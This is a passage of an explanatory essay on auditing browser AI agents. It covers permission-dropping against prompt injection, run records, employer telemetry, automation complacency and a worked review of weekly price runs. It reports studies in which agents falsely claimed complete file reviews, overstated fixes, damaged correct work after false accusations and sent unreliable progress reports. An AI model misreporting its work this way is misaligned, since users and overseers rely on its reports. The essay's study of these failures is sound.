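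Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in general, although he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he linked to was about users getting around a model's rules, not instructions hidden in web pages. The reader accepted that current models might always confuse the two kinds of text, but thought a different architecture might not. Another reader replied that two parties with shared knowledge can always hide a message from an observer. That is a reasonable argument against relying on filters, but it doesn't rule out a system in which a hidden message can't trigger any action.

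I find David C's position the most convincing for current products. Even many more tests without a successful attack couldn't prove that no other attack would work, and no company has shown a model that reliably separates instructions from data. But an attacker also needs something to steal or an action the agent can take, and developers can limit both without solving the problem inside the model.

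David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. While the analyst's agent reads a stranger's review, it would have no more access to her webmail than the stranger does. The review could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't get the agent to send Calder's offer to anyone.

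The rule would also prevent much of what people want from these agents. An agent that loses access to the analyst's mailbox whenever it reads a supplier's email can't answer that email. Collecting prices and requesting quotes in separate runs would give her some of the rule's protection, if the first run has no logins. But a false price she missed in the table could still end up in her messages to suppliers.

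## What users can find out after a run

A wrong price in Monday's table may go unnoticed until someone questions an order. The analyst then has to work out what the agent read and did from its run record, which is whatever information remains after the run. Parts of this record are in her chat history and browser, others are in the suppliers' systems, and her employer may have some that she can't open.

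### What a run leaves behind

| What remains | Who can see it | How long it lasts | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation, with the agent's summary | The user, and in some companies the employer | Usually until the user deletes it | What the agent reported, and sometimes what it read |
| Screenshots and tool calls (the model's requests to click, type or read) | The user, if the product displays them, and in some companies the employer | Usually as long as the conversation, though the company may keep other copies | What the agent read and did |
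| Browser history | Anyone using that browser profile | Until the user clears it or the browser removes old entries | Which pages the agent opened, but not what it took from them |
| The website's own log | The site's owner, while the user may see her orders or messages | The owner decides | What the account did on that site |
| Permission history | The user, in the product's settings | Anthropic gives no period | What the user had allowed before the agent acted |

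None of these fully shows whether the user could have stopped the agent in time. She has to compare the time the site recorded the action with the time her phone received the first notification. If the portal logged a quote request at 8:04 and the notification arrived at 8:05, it came too late for her to stop the request.

Claude's newer side panel makes it easiest to go back to a run. It saves every session to the user's history, so the analyst can open Monday's session on her phone. Anthropic said in August 2026 that the extension's settings also contain a permission history and a list of approved sites. If she gave a portal lasting permission in September, she may be able to see from that list why Claude didn't ask about it in December.

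Some of the record of a run may be in a browser the user didn't expect. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic lets each user choose between Chrome and the browser in Claude's desktop app. If the preferred browser is offline and the user hasn't asked for it by name, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one. Pages Claude opens in the desktop app's browser won't be in Chrome's history.

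ChatGPT users rely mainly on the conversation to find out what the agent did, because OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of what its extension does in Chrome. The conversation still includes every click, since each one starts as a tool call and OpenAI stores tool calls. But if the agent's last click produces an error message and the agent finishes without looking at the page again, the error won't appear in the conversation. For scheduled tasks, ChatGPT also offers a run history next to the latest result.

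According to Google, users can review their chats in Gemini Apps Activity and find the sites Gemini visited in Chrome's history, marked with a special icon. Digital Citizen's *Chrome's AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* describes a history search that lists pages the user visited separately from pages Gemini visited. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says auto browse writes a work log in the tab as it runs, but he doesn't say whether the log remains after the task.

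Of the three companies, Google shows most clearly which pages the agent opened, by marking them with an icon. The help pages for Claude and ChatGPT don't describe a similar mark, so those agents' visits may look like the user's own. Google's record is also incomplete, because tasks in the remote browser leave their browsing data there instead of in the user's Chrome.

### More evidence, more private data

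A video of the whole run would settle most arguments about a wrong price, but it would also record everything else on the screen. If the agent opens the analyst's inbox to find Calder's offer, the subject lines of twenty unrelated emails stay in the video until it is deleted.

She can get much of the benefit while keeping less. Her tighter saved prompt already asks for each page's address and the exact words around each price, and she could also ask for the time. These details are enough to find the source again, but they are weaker evidence than a screenshot because the model may make mistakes when copying them. She could therefore keep full copies of the suppliers' public price pages, which contain nothing private, and only short quotes from her email.

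Deleting a conversation protects the people mentioned in it but destroys the best evidence of what the agent did. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. The analyst should keep a run's conversation at least until the order that relied on it has arrived. Companies that want no stored copies can't currently arrange this for Claude in Chrome, because Anthropic doesn't support zero data retention for the extension.

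### Whether the agent's summary is enough

The closing summary is the shortest part of the record and probably the part users read most. Google's list of possible mistakes includes "Confirming a task is done when it's not". Several studies from 2026 measured how accurately agents report their work. They mostly tested coding agents, because researchers can log every command a coding agent runs and compare the log with the agent's report.

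In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and turning a software team's list of pending work into a planning brief. All the files fitted into each model's context, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. The researchers told the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

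The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
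| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

When a review was incomplete, Grok usually didn't mention the gap in its report, while Opus 5 either admitted it or falsely claimed to have read everything. Across all models, 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews (80.4%) were misleading because they either omitted the gap or falsely claimed to be complete.

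These figures also show how little a user can conclude when a report mentions no gap. At most 366 such reports came from runs in which the agent had seen something of every file, and 622 came from runs in which it hadn't:

366 / (366 + 622) ≈ 37%

So at most about three in eight of those reports were right to mention no gap. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

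A study of real work found fewer problems, but still many. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from programmers' ordinary sessions with records of what the agents had done. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 of the reports (37%). An unsupported claim may still be true, for example if an agent says a fix works without confirming it, and the fix does work.

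They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

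Agents reported their results far more accurately in *AutoformBench* (2026), where they had to write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Of 2,969 final reports on whether the agent had solved its problem, 2,959 agreed with an independent grader. In the other ten, the agent claimed a success it hadn't achieved. Claude Opus 5 made no errors in 341 reports, although it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of the 100 file-review runs.

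The kind of claim probably explains much of the difference. In *AutoformBench*, each report answers a single yes-or-no question, and software can check the answer. A programmer's agent makes many claims in one report, often about things nobody has tested. Small error rates add up across these claims, as they do over the steps of the quote form. With ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance of at least one wrong claim is about 40%.

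The analyst's agent makes both kinds of claim. She can easily verify "I added three prices to the spreadsheet" by opening the spreadsheet. "I checked all three pages for other prices" is more like the claims that went wrong in the file reviews, though I expect a lower error rate because three pages are much less to read than a folder of code. I wouldn't accept a summary in place of a record for a claim about what the agent read, but a summary is still useful because it gives her specific claims to look up in the record.

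Asking an agent whether it is sure is an unreliable check, because it may give in to an objection even when its work was right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents with false accusations and found that some then damaged correct work. A user who suspects a mistake can ask the agent to show the source without changing anything, or can open the page directly.

A second model can help check a report if it also has the record of the run. Yang and colleagues built a checker that looks for support for each claim in the earlier tool calls and results. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms for both good and bad reports. GPT-6 Astra, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same material, scored about 13 points lower. Such a checker is little use to someone whose browser product doesn't let her export the tool calls.

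### Why people miss errors in reliable systems

A good record is useful only if somebody reads it carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments, many in simulated cockpits, on people who supervise automatic systems. They found that people check such systems too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

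In one well-known type of experiment, participants steer and manage fuel while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They miss more of the system's failures when it has been consistently reliable than when its reliability varies. They do much better when watching the gauges is their only job. The lapse is partly sensible, since attention is limited and a system that is nearly always right seems to need little of it. But it leaves people badly prepared for the first failure after many successes, especially one of a kind they weren't looking for.

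The analyst is in a similar position after twenty correct tables. She may glance at the newest one and see three plausible numbers. If she is watching for a missing price, she can easily overlook a price that belongs to the wrong subscription.

Studies of AI agents fit this pattern but don't prove it applies to the analyst. The professional testers in Anthropic's approval experiment rejected fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Newcomers in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* sometimes praised results even when the task had failed, but growing trust can't explain this because they had only just started. Neither study followed people who review the same weekly task for months. The analyst also has an advantage over a pilot, because a finished table doesn't change while she reads it and she can choose a quiet moment to check it.

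Better displays may help users less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants looked for errors in a web agent's answers. A redesigned view of the agent's steps helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence is a problem if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

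A highlight, like a source citation, draws attention only to what the agent used, so users may overlook a condition the agent missed, even if it is two lines below. A sensible plan can also make a badly executed run look sensible.

Progress displays depend on the agent to report its progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) asked agents for status reports at several points during a task. In one of its two settings, the agents often left out the report or made another tool call instead, and wrong values were a smaller problem. Most of the systems also kept sending reports after the task was done, in 90% to 100% of cases. In the other setting, wrong values were the main problem. A progress bar based on such reports could stand still while the agent works, so software should measure progress from the agent's actions where it can, for example by counting the rows in a spreadsheet.

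The analyst can also open Brightwell's page and write down the price she would have chosen before she looks at the agent's answer. If she sees the agent's $216 first, she will probably search the page for $216 and stop when she finds it. Choosing a price first takes a little longer, but it makes her think about which price is right and gives her a fair chance of catching an error she didn't expect.

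### What an employer can log

Employers can often see more than the user can, depending on the product and plan. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, a company can use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending event data, to stream events from Claude Cowork into its own security software, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* from November 2026. The stream includes every tool call, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved it, rejected it, or had already allowed it. A shared label connects all the events from one request.

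By default, current versions omit the text of the request, Claude's responses and the details of each tool call from the stream. An administrator can add them for sessions that start in Claude's desktop app. Scheduled tasks in the cloud, which run with nobody watching, send only the basic data regardless of this setting.

For the detailed version of the log, Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a technical guide from June 2026, lists a field for the size of a tool's result but none for its contents. The log could therefore show that Claude read a page and received 40 kilobytes, but not what price was on the page. It also cuts off any single piece of input after 512 characters, so it would omit the end of a long email to a supplier.

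Enterprise customers can also get full transcripts through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta version that returns requests, responses and the content of tool calls together, with the employee's email address and the times. It covers Cowork on the desktop, web and mobile apps. Neither this announcement nor the guide to the event stream mentions the Chrome side panel by name, even though the panel now runs as a Cowork session. A company that depends on these records can run a test task in the panel to check which records the API returns.

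OpenAI sells similar services to companies. In December 2025, it introduced a Compliance Logs Platform with logs of administrators' actions, logins and Codex use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists other logged events, such as runs, triggers and the use of skills, nearly all of which reach the log within 30 minutes. That guide covers agents inside a company's ChatGPT workspace, not the Chrome extension. At companies that manage employees' browsers through Google, administrators can search Chrome log events, which include visits to unsafe sites. The icon that marks Gemini's visits in an employee's own history may not appear in those events.

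Managers can learn a lot about staff from these logs. Anthropic's stream always includes the user's email address, so even without any text, a manager could see when an employee starts work, how much she uses the agent and how often she rejects an action. If text logging is on, the manager could also read a request about sick leave that the employee typed into the wrong window. Deleting the request may not immediately prevent the manager from reading it. Cyberhaven, a company that sells data protection software, tells customers that they can retrieve ChatGPT conversations for up to 30 days after an employee has deleted them.

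Such logs are worth keeping, above all for investigating a leak or an unauthorised order. They are much less suitable for judging employees, because a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and staff who know that a manager counts their rejections may reject harmless actions to look attentive.

### Who sent the quote request?

Suppose Northfield receives a quote request for 5,000 licences when the company wanted 500. The analyst thinks the agent made the mistake, while her manager suspects a typing error.

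Northfield's portal probably can't settle this. Its log contains her account, the time, her network address and the type of browser, which would be the same either way because the agent worked in her Chrome with her login. Websites can try to recognise agents by how they move and type, as *FP-Agent* tested, but an ordinary order log doesn't contain that information. If the agent had used a cloud browser, the network address would point to another company's computers. That would be a useful clue, though an employee working through a remote connection could also have an unfamiliar address.

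Her employer could compare the times in the portal's log with those in Claude's. If the portal logged the request at 8:04:12 and Claude's log shows a tool call at 8:04:11, Claude very likely sent it. If Claude was idle from eight to nine, she very likely sent it herself. The comparison is less certain if she was correcting the form while Claude was working on it, because Claude may have clicked the button after she typed the number.

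A log may not establish who was responsible for an action, even if it proves that the agent clicked. It may record that the user approved a number, but it can't show whether the user read the number first.

Companies can avoid much of this by giving the agent its own account on the portal, with permission to prepare quote requests but not to send orders. The portal's log would then separate the agent's work from hers. The company would have to pay for and maintain another account, and some suppliers may not allow it. A separate account is hardly worth the trouble for one request a month, but is probably worth it for an agent that changes customer records every day.

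### Reviewing a month of Monday runs

Suppose the analyst's saved prompt has run on four Mondays. It contains the addresses of the three suppliers' price pages, asks for the annual price per user with the words around it, and adds one row to a spreadsheet. It shouldn't send anything. At the end of the month she has twelve prices:

| | Brightwell | Calder | Northfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $216 | $228 | $240 |
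| Week 2 | $216 | $228 | $240 |
| Week 3 | $216 | $228 | $210 |
| Week 4 | $216 | $228 | $210 |

To check whether there were four runs, she counts the sessions in her history and the rows in the spreadsheet, and the numbers match. If there were four rows but only three sessions, she would want to know where the extra row came from.

The suppliers' live pages can confirm only the newest prices, so she checks all three prices in the table's latest row. She starts from each supplier's home page instead of using the addresses in the record, and writes down each price before looking at the table. Brightwell charges $216, as the agent reported. Northfield charges $240, with a first-year offer of $210 for new customers. Calder charges $234, but the table has $228.

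The session for week 4 gives Calder's price as "$228 per user per year", and the source page does contain those words. But Calder has moved its price list to a new page and left the old one online. The agent followed its instructions and copied the text correctly. If the user had checked only whether the quote matched the page, she would have marked the price as right.

**What happened with Northfield?** The price changed in week 3, so she opens that session and finds "first year only" beside the $210. She has to decide whether to count such offers. Northfield is the cheapest for one year, but over two years it would cost $450 per user and Brightwell $432, assuming neither changes its price. She adds her decision to the saved prompt.

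**Were the older rows right?** She has already looked at the one price that changed. She also picks an unchanged price at random, Brightwell's in week 2, and looks in that session for a screenshot or the page text. If the session contains only the agent's quote, she can confirm that the spreadsheet matches the quote but not that the quote matched the page. A copy of the page in a public web archive might show whether it did.

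**Did the agent do anything else?** The table can't show this, so she looks through her sent emails, the list of requests in each supplier's portal and the earlier versions of the spreadsheet, which are all separate from the agent's report. She also checks the permission history for sites she doesn't remember approving. The whole review might take half an hour, mostly spent on the three live pages and the three sessions she opens.

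She can't learn everything from the records, however long she spends. No record of the agent's work can show when Calder introduced its new price, because the agent never opened the page that had it. She would have to ask Calder. If the quote from week 2 contains only the words around $240, she also can't tell whether Northfield introduced its offer in week 3 or had advertised it all along and the model had ignored it until then. A full copy of the week 2 page would have shown whether the offer was already there.

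She could ask Claude why it switched to $210. It would probably give a reasonable explanation, but it would be writing it weeks later, perhaps with a newer model, and she couldn't check whether it was the real reason.
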